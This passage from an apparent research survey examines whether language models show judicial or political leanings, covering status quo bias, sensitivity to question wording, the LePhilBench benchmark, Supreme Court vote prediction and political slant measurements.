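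The instruction may explain part of the result. It was to answer based on the law in June 2022, when the Court's precedents forbade abortion bans before viability, so the default answer on abortion correctly stated the doctrine on that date. The *Grutter* question is more revealing because it was about what the Court should do.

Coan and Surden prefer a third explanation, which they call "small-c" conservatism. Models predict likely text, and Coan and Surden expected this to favour established positions. If they are right, the models would keep a conservative precedent just as readily, and might favour an existing policy that no court had considered.

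Seth Wynes and two colleagues at the University of Waterloo tested for a preference of this kind in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*. Models recommended a plan 70% of the time when it was already in place and 34% of the time when it was new, according to the university's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026). In one scenario, described in ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks whether to require wind turbines to pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against the requirement, but when the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

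The policy test used 24 such scenarios, with the size of the trade-off set at every whole percentage from 1 to 100, and collected 28,800 responses from six chatbots. Only about 6% of the variation depended on which chatbot was answering, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern. Advice on recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of the bias, so it may be specific to certain kinds of decision. These could include whether to overturn a precedent, which looks more like a policy question than a question about a recipe.

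A habit of answering "no" could produce some of the same results. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes an experiment in which models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas and tended to answer "no", even when an equivalent question called for "yes". In the turbine example, a chatbot with this habit would answer "no" both to introducing the pause and to repealing it. But the habit cannot explain the default answers in Coan and Surden's simulation, because keeping the precedents required a "yes" on abortion and a "no" on *Grutter*.

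A researcher can distinguish a preference for existing policy from a political leaning by comparing a model's responses to proposals from both sides. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) did this with Swiss referendums. The models leaned left on an abstract policy questionnaire, but their referendum votes came closest to those of the centrist parties. Two models voted no on 83% to 94% of the referendums, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals, which suggests an aversion to change rather than a political preference. Barmettler singles out only these two models, so a strong preference for the status quo is probably not universal, though GPT-4o's apparent habit of affirming in the war-crimes appeal may be another example.

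The law has since changed, which makes the explanations easier to tell apart. The table shows what each explanation would predict if a researcher asked a model these questions, specifying the relevant date but not naming a method.

| Question | Deference to precedent | Liberal leaning | Preference for what exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022: should the Court overrule *Grutter*? | No | No | No |
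| December 2026: should the Court overrule *Dobbs*? | No | Yes | No |
| December 2026: may a university keep a race-conscious admissions policy that it has used for decades? | No | Yes | Yes |

The first question is close to the one Coan and Surden asked, and it cannot distinguish the explanations. The other two can, because each explanation predicts a different pair of answers to them. But a model that answered "no" to everything would look deferential, so the researcher would also have to ask whether the Court should keep *Dobbs* and whether the university must end its policy.

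### Ordinary meaning and the form of the question

Some judges hope that models can supply the evidence of ordinary usage that textualists rely on. Judge Newsom consulted ChatGPT in a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline. He reasoned that models train on so much everyday language that they can usefully predict how people use words.

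Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested that reasoning on 138 invented insurance disputes. An earlier study had asked more than 1,300 American native English speakers whether the policyholders were covered, and had collected about 30 answers for each dispute. Purushothama and colleagues put the same disputes to 15 models, using nine forms of the question. Some forms reversed the order of "yes" and "no" or offered lettered options, and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the policyholder was, or was not, covered. All nine forms ask about the same thing, so a consistent model should reach the same conclusion in each.

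In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model found coverage at least once and no coverage at least once. When Meta's Llama 70B was asked whether it agreed with a statement, changing "is covered" to "is not covered" in that statement shifted the share of disputes in which it found coverage by 44 percentage points.

Counting only unanimous answers understates how consistent the better models were, because one differing answer among nine counts as inconsistency. GPT-4 was unanimous on only 5 of the 138 disputes, but it gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine forms on 125. Some of the forms are also hard for people, who might be confused when asked whether they disagree with the statement that John is not covered. Even when the researchers excluded the four most disruptive forms, though, the models were unanimous only a third of the time.

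Consistency alone does not show that a model's judgments match people's. One version of Llama 8B answered "not covered" to all 138 disputes on the plainest form of the question, so Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models' answers with human answers. GPT-4 did best. On the plainest form, its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation between disputes in the share of people who answered "covered". Those of the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama accounted for 52%, and none of the other models exceeded 27% on any form.

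GPT-4 matched the majority of people in 83% of disputes under the most favourable conversion of its probabilities into yes or no. Always answering "covered" would have matched them in 61%. In one dispute, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the walls. The policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of the people did.

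Purushothama and colleagues conclude that such models are not ready for this use and warn of "prompt shopping", in which a party rewords the question until the model gives the answer that party wants. The warning seems justified for the models they tested, but most of those were small open models with little training beyond next-word prediction, chosen to test the claim that a huge volume of text is enough. Current models may be much more consistent. When Barmettler asked models the same policy questions in different languages, consistency ranged from 50% for a Mistral model to 98% for GPT-5.4.

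### A leaning must survive rewording

Answers changed with the prompt in both the simulation and the insurance study, but the changes mean different things. When a prompt replaces living constitutionalism with originalism, a different answer may show that the model is following the instruction. The answer should stay the same if the prompt only reverses "yes" and "no". Counterarguments are an intermediate case, because only a good one is a reason to reconsider.

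A result from one wording is therefore weak evidence of a model's jurisprudential leaning. Suppose a model gives the originalist answer to 60% of open constitutional questions in one wording and 42% in an equivalent one. A researcher who used only the first wording would call the model an originalist, and one who used only the second might call it a living constitutionalist. It is safer to ask each question in several equivalent forms, including a reversed one, and to repeat each form several times. A model that still favours one theory across the whole set has a leaning, but if the favoured theory changes with the form, the test has measured the effect of the wording.

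Coan and Surden's default answers have not passed such a test. They come from one wording of each question, and they changed after one round of argument. OpenAI and Anthropic have also replaced both models several times since, so the results may not describe the models lawyers use now. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) and similar work give newer models profiles of individual justices and their philosophies, which tests how well a model can follow a description rather than how it answers without one. A rerun on current models would need the later date, the reversed questions and neutral requests to reconsider. It should also include deliberately poor arguments, because a model that changes its answer as readily for a bad argument as for a good one is only agreeing with the user.

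## Reading judicial philosophy in Supreme Court opinions: the LePhilBench tests

Lawyers usually learn a judge's philosophy by reading the judge's opinions. A researcher could study a language model the same way, by having it write opinions and examining the reasoning, but would need a reliable way to label the philosophy in a legal text. LePhilBench, a benchmark from October 2026, comes closest to providing one. Its tests use only opinions by human justices, so they measure how well models recognise a judicial philosophy and predict votes from it, not which philosophy a model prefers.

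### Recognising a method of interpretation

Earlier benchmarks test a narrower kind of recognition. *LegalBench*, a 2023 collection of legal tests, includes tasks in which a model reads a passage from a judicial opinion and decides whether the court relied on plain meaning or on dictionaries. These tasks test whether a model can identify a court's reasoning, so a model could classify every passage correctly and still write purposivist opinions itself.

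In *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level*, Ringe (2026) built a similar test from 28 decisions of the German Federal Constitutional Court. The model has to identify sentences that support the court's reading of a statute and label each with the canon or canons it uses. The test covers four canons, or recognised types of interpretive argument. A grammatical argument relies on the meaning of the words, a systematic one on how a provision fits with others, and a historical one on what the legislature intended. An objective-teleological argument relies on the structure of the subject matter and the ethical principles behind the law.

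The correct label for a sentence can depend on the sentence before it. In one decision, the court quotes the word "redetermination" from section 46 of the federal electoral law to interpret section 37. The argument is therefore systematic, but without the previous sentence, which shows that the court is interpreting section 37, it would look like a grammatical argument about section 46.

Ringe tested four models and scored them by F1, which combines the share of a model's positive labels that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. The models' averages ranged from 70.4 to 79.2 out of 100 across seven yes-or-no decisions, only four of which concern the canons. Grammatical arguments were usually the easiest to identify and systematic ones the hardest.

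The scheme would need changes before anyone could use it on American constitutional opinions. It leaves out readings based on precedent, which are common in US Supreme Court opinions. Its historical canon concerns the legislature's intentions, which most originalists no longer rely on.

### Fourteen questions about each opinion

Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, built LePhilBench around fourteen questions that a law professor helped design. Each question has two opposing views as options and a third, "Unknown/Hard to Say", for everything else.

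| Subject | First view (−1) | Second view (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| Law and morality | Natural law | Legal positivism |
| Role of government | Conservatism | Liberalism |
| Equality | Same treatment for all | Correcting disadvantage |
| Rules and consequences | Formalism | Pragmatism |
| Role of judges | Restraint | Activism |
| Source of justice | Fair procedures | Just outcomes |
| Government power | Scepticism | Deference |
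| Precedent | Following it | Revising it as conditions change |
| Reading legal texts | Textualism | Purposivism |
| Constitutional meaning | Originalism | Living constitutionalism |
| Main aim of law | Freedom from interference | Social order and welfare |
| Majorities and minorities | Majority will | Minority rights |
| Individual rights | Overriding public interests | Balanced against public interests |
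| Range of meaning | One uniform meaning | Several reasonable meanings |

The questions overlap, so one feature of an opinion can determine two labels. An opinion that strikes down a surveillance law to protect privacy, for example, would probably count as activist on the role of judges and as sceptical on government power. The third option also covers several situations. An annotator might choose it because the opinion is in a tax case that doesn't involve the meaning of the Constitution, because the opinion mixes both methods, or because its author belongs to neither camp, which Solum's definitions of originalism and living constitutionalism allow.

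The full dataset contains 489 cases that the Supreme Court decided under Chief Justice John Roberts between December 2005 and June 2025. Each has exactly one opinion of the Court and one dissent. That rule excludes both unanimous decisions, such as *Catholic Charities*, and cases with two dissents, so the dataset probably makes the justices look more divided than they are across all their cases.

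For the test set, Zheng and colleagues selected the five latest majority opinions and five latest dissents by each of the eleven justices with the most opinions. This gave 110 cases and 220 opinions, counting both sides of each case. Three annotators with legal training answered all fourteen questions for every opinion, producing 9,240 labels. Each annotator needed more than an hour per case, so the other 379 cases have no human labels.

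### How far the annotators agreed

Two annotators chosen at random gave the same label 69% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since there are only three options and annotators choose some more often than others. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement among three or more people, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

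A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The annotators' kappa was 0.474. Chance agreement, calculated from the two figures, was about 41%, so the annotators achieved 28 of the 59 percentage points of possible agreement beyond chance. By a common convention, values between 0.41 and 0.60 count as moderate agreement.

This limits what any model can score. Zheng and colleagues compare a model's label with each annotator's, so when the annotators split two to one, no answer can match all three. The 69% figure implies that they were unanimous on between 54% and 69% of the questions. A model that always gave the most popular label would therefore match individual annotators only 79% to 85% of the time, so a score of 80% could be close to the maximum.

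Agreement among the annotators ranged from 76% to 81% on five questions, including textualism against purposivism and formalism against pragmatism. It was lowest on the two kinds of equality (51%) and on conservatism against liberalism (53%), with originalism in between. A researcher could therefore measure textualism with some confidence but would struggle to separate legal method from politics with the same questionnaire, because the annotators often disagreed about which opinions were politically conservative.

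Even the high agreement figures need careful interpretation. Most judicial opinions argue that a law has one correct meaning, so the annotators may have agreed about uniform meaning largely because they gave nearly every opinion the same label. A kappa for that question would show this, but Zheng and colleagues report only a single kappa for all fourteen questions.

### Models as annotators

Ten models released in 2026 labelled the same opinions. On the five questions where the human annotators agreed most, the models on average matched an individual annotator 75% to 79% of the time, slightly below the agreement between annotators. On the questions about equality and political ideology, the models averaged 48% and 54%, also close to the human figures. The models chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often where the annotators had disagreed.

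When a model and an annotator differed, most often the annotator had picked a side and the model had not. The exceptions were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which most often picked the opposite side. That error is more serious because it counts as evidence for the wrong philosophy.

The figures support the claim that models apply this questionnaire to these opinions about as consistently as the annotators did. Zheng and colleagues go further and conclude that models can understand legal philosophy about as well as people with legal training. The prompt told the models to ignore a justice's reputation, but a model that recognises an opinion by Antonin Scalia might still label it originalist based on his reputation rather than its reasoning, and such a model would do worse on opinions by unknown authors.

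Every model agreed more closely with the annotators when it read the majority opinion and the dissent together. The annotators had also read both, so the models may have done better only because they had the same material. A dissent can also make a method easier to see. If the majority cites the text and the dissent accuses it of ignoring the statute's purpose, a reader can tell that the choice of method mattered.

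### From labels to a judge's profile

The second LePhilBench task is to predict a justice's vote from that justice's philosophy. Zheng and colleagues built each profile from opinions the justice had written before the case, using labels supplied by models. They coded the first view on each question as −1, the second as +1 and "unknown" as 0, then averaged the nonzero values for each question.

Here is an invented justice with four earlier opinions:

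| Earlier opinion | Textualism (−1) or purposivism (+1) | Originalism (−1) or living constitutionalism (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| Tax statute | −1 | 0 |
| Employment statute | −1 | 0 |
| Search of a home | +1 | −1 |
| Immigration statute | −1 | 0 |
| Profile | −0.50 | −1.00 |

The first score is the sum of the four labels, −2, divided by 4, and indicates a justice who is usually a textualist. The second indicates a completely consistent originalist, but it is based on a single opinion. A justice with twenty originalist opinions and none on the other side would also score −1.00, and the model is given only the score, not the number of opinions.

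Zheng and colleagues also tried giving recent opinions more weight, with the weight halving every five years. Suppose a justice wrote two originalist opinions ten years before the case and a living-constitutionalist one just before it. The plain average is −0.33. With weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 1, the score becomes +0.33, and the justice is classed as a living constitutionalist instead of an originalist. In practice the weighting made little difference, improving predictions by 11.9 percentage points on average, compared with 11.7 for the plain average.

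To make a prediction, the model receives the facts of the case, a yes-or-no legal question and the profile, but not the justice's name. Each case appears twice, once with a justice from the majority as the target and once with a dissenter. In the control condition the model receives no profile, so the two versions are identical. If it gives the same answer to both, it is right about one justice and wrong about the other, so its overall accuracy is 50%.

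| Average of ten models | Majority justices | Dissenting justices | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| With profile | 82.9% | 40.6% | 61.7% |

With the profiles, accuracy on dissenters rose by 31 points and accuracy on majority justices fell by 8. This suggests the profiles carried some information, because meaningless numbers might have unsettled the models' predictions and moved the two accuracies in those directions by equal amounts. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 71% overall and GPT-5.6 Luna only 52%.

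But the average model still predicted the Court's answer for 59% of the dissenters. Only Gemini 3.7 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 were right about more than half of them.

When Zheng and colleagues supplied a justice's score on just one of the fourteen questions, accuracy rose for every question except the one on precedent, which lowered it slightly. This may be because a justice's respect for precedent depends on the precedent, and justices as different as Alito and Kagan can defend the same one, as they did in *Ramos*.

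A gain of about 10 points remained after the question about conservatism and liberalism was removed. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the other questions are informative on their own. They are, but some of that information may still be political, because a justice's views on equality, government power and minority rights are also good clues to whether the justice is liberal.

### Why the 91% probably reflects recall

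Without a profile, the models gave the Court's answer in 91% of cases. The prompt asked them to predict a justice's answer, not to give their own, so this result doesn't show that they agreed with the Roberts Court's philosophy.

The Court's majorities also have no single philosophy. Thirteen justices, both liberal and conservative, each wrote at least five majority opinions and five dissents in the test set. A model with a consistent originalist or living-constitutionalist leaning should have sided with many of the dissents.

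Zheng and colleagues attribute most of the 91% to recall of the decisions. All the cases date from June 2025 or earlier, and the models came out in 2026, so the training text probably included the rulings and a lot of commentary on them. The prompt told the models not to use the actual outcome, but a model can't easily ignore a famous ruling it has learned.

Forecasts of undecided cases are usually less accurate. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a model on fifteen years of Supreme Court filings and decisions and tested it on a later term that was not in its training data. It correctly predicted 82% of case outcomes and 74% of individual votes. A website that combines human predictions got 76% of outcomes and 80% of votes right that term.

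The difference between 82% and 91% is not conclusive, because a term has only about 50 to 60 argued cases and LePhilBench includes only divided ones. Divided cases could be easier to predict, since Stiglitz's model correctly predicted 90% of the decisions issued in June, when many of the most ideological rulings come out. But that model had the briefs and the oral argument, while the LePhilBench models had only a summary of the facts and a question. Claude Opus 5 still gave the Court's answer 97% of the time, which is hard to explain as forecasting.

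Other studies differ on how much recall affects results on legal tests. In *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the right holding from five options 74% of the time when given only a case's citation. But models specialised for such choices barely depended on this knowledge. Their accuracy fell by about two points or less when the researchers replaced the case names and citations in a full passage with invented ones.

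*Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) reports no sign that models were more accurate on European court decisions they could have seen in training, though its comparison cannot rule out memorisation. Most of those decisions were discussed far less than a divided US Supreme Court ruling. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which uses cases from the European Court of Human Rights, notes that models are especially likely to memorise heavily discussed cases.

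Recall may also explain part of the gain from profiles. Suppose a model remembers that the Court ruled six to three with the liberal justices in dissent. If the profile favours minority rights and living constitutionalism, the model can infer that the target justice is probably one of the three and answer correctly without reasoning about the legal question. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that models may identify justices this way. They suggest testing with unfamiliar cases and altered profiles, which would show whether a model bases its predictions on the philosophy or on the remembered vote.

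### A prediction made before the ruling

The surest way to prevent a model from recalling a ruling is to ask for its prediction before the court decides. On 17 June 2026, National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) published predictions for *Chatrie v. United States* from three commercial products for lawyers, Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, Harvey, and LexisNexis's Protégé. The case arose from the robbery of a Virginia credit union. Police used a "geofence" warrant to obtain location data from Google on phones within 150 metres of the building. The data led them to Okello Chatrie, who argued that the police had violated the Fourth Amendment.

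Each product received the same prompt, the main briefs, part of the case record and the oral argument transcript. All three predicted that the Supreme Court would reverse the appeals court, although fourteen of that court's fifteen judges had voted against Chatrie. Two products predicted a 5–4 vote, and the third predicted 7–2.

The Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026, the same day as *Slaughter*. It held that the police had conducted a search, because people reasonably expect the location data from their phones to be private. The vote was six to three, with Thomas, Alito and Barrett dissenting (UNC School of Government, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026).

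| Prediction | Vote | Justice predicted wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms 1 and 2 | 5–4 for reversal | Kavanaugh, who joined the majority |
| Platform 3 | 7–2 for reversal | Barrett, who dissented |

All three were therefore right about which side would prevail, and each correctly predicted eight of the nine votes. National Law Review did not reveal which product made which prediction, so the result cannot be used to rank them. The Court did not do exactly what they predicted, because it vacated the ruling and sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the search was reasonable, as the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court finds geofence warrants constitute a search under Fourth Amendment* reported.

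The products predicted the votes more accurately than the reasons. All three predicted that Gorsuch would stress property rights, and he wrote that the location data belonged among a person's "papers and effects". But they also predicted that the majority would object to the lack of judicial supervision over the later steps, in which police narrowed the list of phones and obtained names. The majority left that issue open, and only Jackson and Sotomayor addressed it in a concurrence. Platform 3 predicted Kavanaugh's vote correctly but based it on this objection, while the opinion he joined gave a different reason.

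One case is weak evidence of skill. The Court overturns most of the rulings it agrees to review, so three predictions of reversal are unremarkable. The justices' questions at oral argument may also have revealed some of the votes. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the same term. It found that much of the models' accuracy on individual votes came from relying on the usual ideological line-up rather than analyzing the case. The models also predicted ideological splits too often, especially in politically prominent cases that the justices resolved on narrow technical grounds.

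### Imitating a justice's questions

Imitating a justice at oral argument is harder than predicting a vote. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* tested models on this task, using 62 cases from 2024 and having the models generate questions that particular justices might ask a lawyer. Human readers found many of the questions realistic and sometimes preferred them to the real ones, possibly because the models kept asking about the law, while justices also make jokes and comment on procedure.

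One version of the prompt described the justice's judicial philosophy and political leaning, but this did not noticeably change how adversarial the questions were. The researchers did not measure whether it changed the kind of legal argument in the questions.

The simulated justices also rarely objected when they should have. In one test, a lawyer made political remarks that conflicted with the justice's known views, and in another, the lawyer abandoned the client's case and argued for the other side. The models challenged the lawyer less than 10% of the time in both tests. A simulated Scalia with this flaw is not much use for studying what an originalist would say under pressure.

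### Applying the questions to opinions written by models

Zheng and colleagues' questionnaire could help measure a model's own jurisprudential leaning if it were applied to opinions the model wrote. The researcher would ask the model to decide each case and give reasons, without naming a theory, because Coan and Surden's models produced originalist opinions when told to. The labels would then describe the method in the model's default answer.

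The cases should be new or invented. Otherwise, the model might reproduce a justice's opinion from its training data, and the annotators would label that justice's philosophy instead of the model's. Pending cases, such as *Chatrie* in June, are realistic but soon become unsuitable for testing later models. Invented cases stay usable for longer if the researcher keeps them private.

The law must also leave the choice of method open, and since *Kennedy* it often has not done so in church-state cases. A legal expert would need to record whether precedent requires a particular method in each case. The researcher could then exclude the cases where it does from the originalism score.

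Annotators read LePhilBench opinions in pairs, so each opinion by a model would need an opposing one. The model could give its decision and then write both opinions, though the one for the losing side might be weaker. A lawyer could write the opposing opinion instead, but this would cost more. In either case, the annotators should not know which opinions came from a model.

A score of zero would not be a sensible definition of neutrality, because judges generally start from the text of a statute. A model that scored −0.4 on textualism might be less textualist than most judges. To check, a researcher would need to compare the model's opinions with those of human judges on the same cases. Comparing several models with one another would show which leans furthest, but not whether any of them departs from ordinary judicial practice.

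The number of cases also affects the score's precision. Suppose a model writes 100 opinions, and annotators find evidence about originalism in 40 of them, labelling 25 originalist and 15 living constitutionalist. The score is (−25 + 15) / 40 = −0.25, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.30, which is compatible with a moderate originalist leaning or with none. To halve the margin, the researcher would need about 160 opinions labelled on that question, or 400 opinions in all.

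At an hour per case, three people labeling the same 400 cases would need at least 1,200 hours in total. Models could do most of this work, since they agree with the annotators almost as well as the annotators agree with each other. It would be safer to use models from several companies and have people check a sample, in case a model judges its own style differently from that of others. More labels would reduce the error from random disagreement but not from a shared misunderstanding. If every annotator treated any mention of history as originalism, a larger sample would make the score more precise but still wrong.

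The labels would still describe the reasons a model gives, which may not determine its decision, as with the students in Posner and Saran's war-crimes experiment. The average can also hide the fact that a model chooses its method to suit the result. If a model writes an originalist opinion when history favours the police and a pragmatic one when history favours the defendant, its average could be near zero, making it look neutral. To detect this, the researcher would need versions of each case with historical evidence favouring opposite sides.

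## Model opinions on 32 Supreme Court cases, compared with the public and the Court

Asking a model whether it agrees with a Supreme Court decision takes far less work than having it write an opinion and then labeling the reasoning. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, T.y.s.s and colleagues (2025) asked eight models about 32 cases and compared their answers with the views of survey respondents, the votes of the justices and the text that models learn from. The results concern political opinion, but a reader could mistake them for results about law because the questions come from court cases.

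### How the study scored an opinion

The questions come from a survey of Americans that Stephen Jessee and two colleagues ran in 2010, 2020 and 2021. One question covers *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (2020), in which the Court voted 5–4 to block New York's pandemic limits on attendance at religious services. Of all respondents, 53.6% agreed with the decision, compared with 77.4% of Republicans and 29.0% of Democrats.

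Each question describes what "some people" and "other people" think, then ends with "What do you think?", and the model must pick a side. Each model answered every question 30 times, across six versions that varied the option order and reply format. A model that sided with the churches in 24 of its 30 answers would score 0.80 on *Cuomo*. The public scores 0.536. The Court scores 5/9, or about 0.56, because Xu and colleagues base its score on the split in the justices' votes. They call the 32 scores together a preference distribution.

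To measure opinion in training text, Xu and colleagues searched five public text collections, drawn mostly from the web, for documents that matched each case's keywords and parties. Llama 3 70B then rated every document from 1 (strongly against the stated opinion) to 5 (strongly supportive), and the researchers averaged the ratings. In Dolma, one of the collections, 96 documents on *Cuomo* averaged 3.57, slightly above neutral.

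### Correlations with people and with training text

The study compared sets of scores using Pearson's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two sets rise and fall together from case to case, but ignores their overall level. If Democrats supported three decisions at rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, and a model supported them at 75%, 80% and 85%, the correlation would be 1, even though the model backed all three decisions and most Democrats opposed the first.

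The clearest result was for OLMo, an open model whose developers published its training text, Dolma. The version of OLMo tuned to follow instructions correlated with Dolma at 0.63, and a less heavily tuned version at 0.57. With 32 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.63 figure is about 0.36 to 0.80, so the correlation is positive but its strength is uncertain. Correlations with survey respondents were not significant except for Llama 3 70B, which correlated with Democrats at 0.48, and T0, an older model, which correlated with the public as a whole.

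One correlation can be larger than another by luck. Both correlations also share the same model's answers, which rules out the usual test for independent samples. Xu and colleagues therefore used a version of the Williams test. If a model's correlations with two groups are r₁ and r₂, the groups correlate with each other at r₃, and there are n cases, then

t = (r₁ − r₂) × √[(n − 1)(1 + r₃)] / √[2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + (r₁ + r₂)²(1 − r₃)³/4]

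where K = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₃² + 2r₁r₂r₃. With 32 cases, t must exceed about 2.05 before the difference counts as significant at the usual 5% level.

Llama 3 70B's answers correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, another of the text collections, and at 0.48 with Democrats. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference between the two correlations, and t would be only about 0.27 if RedPajama and Democrats correlated with each other at 0.2. If the two sources being compared were again correlated at 0.2, OLMo's correlation of 0.63 would be significantly larger than another only if the other were about 0.24 or lower. GPT-4o and both versions of OLMo did match Dolma, RedPajama and a third collection, OSCAR, significantly better than they matched the human groups.

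For most of the eight models, the evidence supports a weaker claim than Xu and colleagues' conclusion that models strongly reflect the political leanings in their training data. Every model except T0 and the multilingual BLOOMZ correlated with the same three collections, whether or not it had trained on them, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training text. T0 trained on one of the five collections, C4, but its correlation with C4 was not significant. These results fit the idea that models share the general outlook of English-language web text better than the idea that each has memorised its own training text.

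Some of the document ratings are also doubtful. Llama 3 70B's ratings correlated reasonably well with a human reader's (0.68), but Llama is one of the eight models tested, so any slant in how it reads documents could create a match with its own answers. Some averages are hard to believe. Documents on the two 2020 cases about access to President Trump's financial records averaged between 1.5 and 1.6, which suggests almost uniform opposition to rulings that about 61% of the public supported. Either opposition was far more common in the documents than among the public, or some ratings recorded the wrong side.

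### What a correlation with the Court can show

T0's correlation with the public was significantly larger than its correlation with the Court. The Court's score for each case is the share of justices in the majority, which runs from about 0.5 for a close case to 1 for a unanimous one. The correlation with the Court therefore measures whether a model supports decisions more firmly when the justices were more united, so the difference does not show that T0 follows popular opinion over the law. If a model sided with the Court in all 30 answers on every case, its correlation would be undefined because its scores would not vary.

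The questions also ask for an opinion about a policy, when the Court may have decided something narrower. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had looked up a licence plate in an official database for money. The Court held that he had not broken a federal computer-crime statute, because he was entitled to use the database. Only 32% of the public agreed with the decision, with almost no difference between the political parties. Someone who thinks that such an officer belongs in prison is expressing a view about what the law should be, and may know that the statute does not cover what he did.

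Agreement with an old decision can even conflict with current doctrine. In *June Medical Services v. Russo* (2020), the Court struck down a Louisiana restriction on abortion doctors, relying on precedents that it overruled two years later in *Dobbs*. Xu and colleagues collected their GPT answers in November 2024, so a model that supported the *June Medical* decision would have agreed with the 2020 majority but not with the law when the answers were collected. A model's correlation with the Court therefore doesn't show whether it states the law correctly.

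### Constitutional arguments in Italy

An older study, *Legal Minds, Algorithmic Decisions* (Bignotti and Camassa, 2024), comes closer to testing legal reasoning. It gave a 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo the facts of 17 Italian Constitutional Court rulings from 1975 to 2023. Most concern assisted reproduction or who a child's legal parents are, and a few concern abortion or the end of life. In each case, an applicant challenged a law as unconstitutional, and in some the State defended it. The model had to take a position and support it with articles of the constitution.

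The researchers converted the arguments into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, using software they had trained to place opposing legal arguments far apart. They measured the cosine distance between GPT-4's arguments and those of each party. A distance of 0 means two vectors point the same way, and 1 means they are unrelated. The table gives the average distances when GPT-4 was given a shortened description of each case.

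| Court's decision on the challenge | Distance to applicant | Distance to Court | Distance to State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Partly upheld | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Rejected | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Inadmissible | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

GPT-4's positions were close to the applicants' whether the applicants won or lost, and this pattern held over five repetitions. Applicants usually argued for the more progressive reading, so Bignotti and Camassa conclude that GPT-4 favours progressive interpretations. They also found that its answers often left out competing values, for instance by defending embryo research without discussing the case for protecting embryos.

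Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 developed the challenger's framing, since even the shortened description set out the constitutional challenge. A model that tends to side with whoever challenges a law would look progressive in these cases but conservative in a set of American challenges to gun restrictions. Bignotti and Camassa would have needed some conservative challenges to distinguish this tendency from a progressive leaning. Their result is still relevant here because GPT-4 was arguing about what a constitution requires, and where the Court rejected a challenge, it often argued for a reading the Court had not accepted. But the prompt asked for its own position, so this does not show that it would have misreported the ruling.

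### Political slant in newer models

The models in both studies are old, but measurements from 2025 and 2026 still mostly find that models lean left. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used a popular voting-advice questionnaire to compare models' answers with the positions of German parties. The answers favoured left-leaning parties, most strongly in larger models.

In June 2026, the *Washington Post* tested six models on more than two dozen political questions, after President Trump ordered that AI tools be "neutral". The models had to answer in no more than 30 words, and a reporter recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The percentages below come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

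| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers, and Claude did in 57%. GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments in one answer. An Anthropic spokesperson objected that the test does not reflect how most people use Claude, which normally has more room for context. The word limit probably pushed some models towards one side, but Gemini's answers usually included both. Google and OpenAI said they could not reproduce their models' one-sided answers.

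One question was about *Citizens United* (2010), which loosened restrictions on corporate spending in elections. OpenAI's model replied that the decision should be overturned, while the Google and Anthropic models presented opposing views. OpenAI's answer is a clear political opinion but contains no legal error, since saying that a decision should be overturned implies that it still binds the lower courts. The opinion isn't unusual either. *Citizens United* is among the 32 cases in Xu and colleagues' study, and only 44% of respondents in 2010 agreed with the decision.

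Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* places some of the same products differently, based on two multiple-choice political quizzes given to seven chatbots. Arya, which the social network Gab markets as conservative, gave conservative answers to almost every question, yet in the *Post*'s test it made left-leaning arguments twelve times more often than right-leaning ones. Grok scored on the left in one quiz, although its answers to the other had moved to the right since an earlier test. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly refused to answer. Brookings and the *Post* tested different versions of the models, but they also set different tasks, and a model tuned to choose a conservative option may not produce a conservative argument in its own words.

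### Models on a scale with the justices

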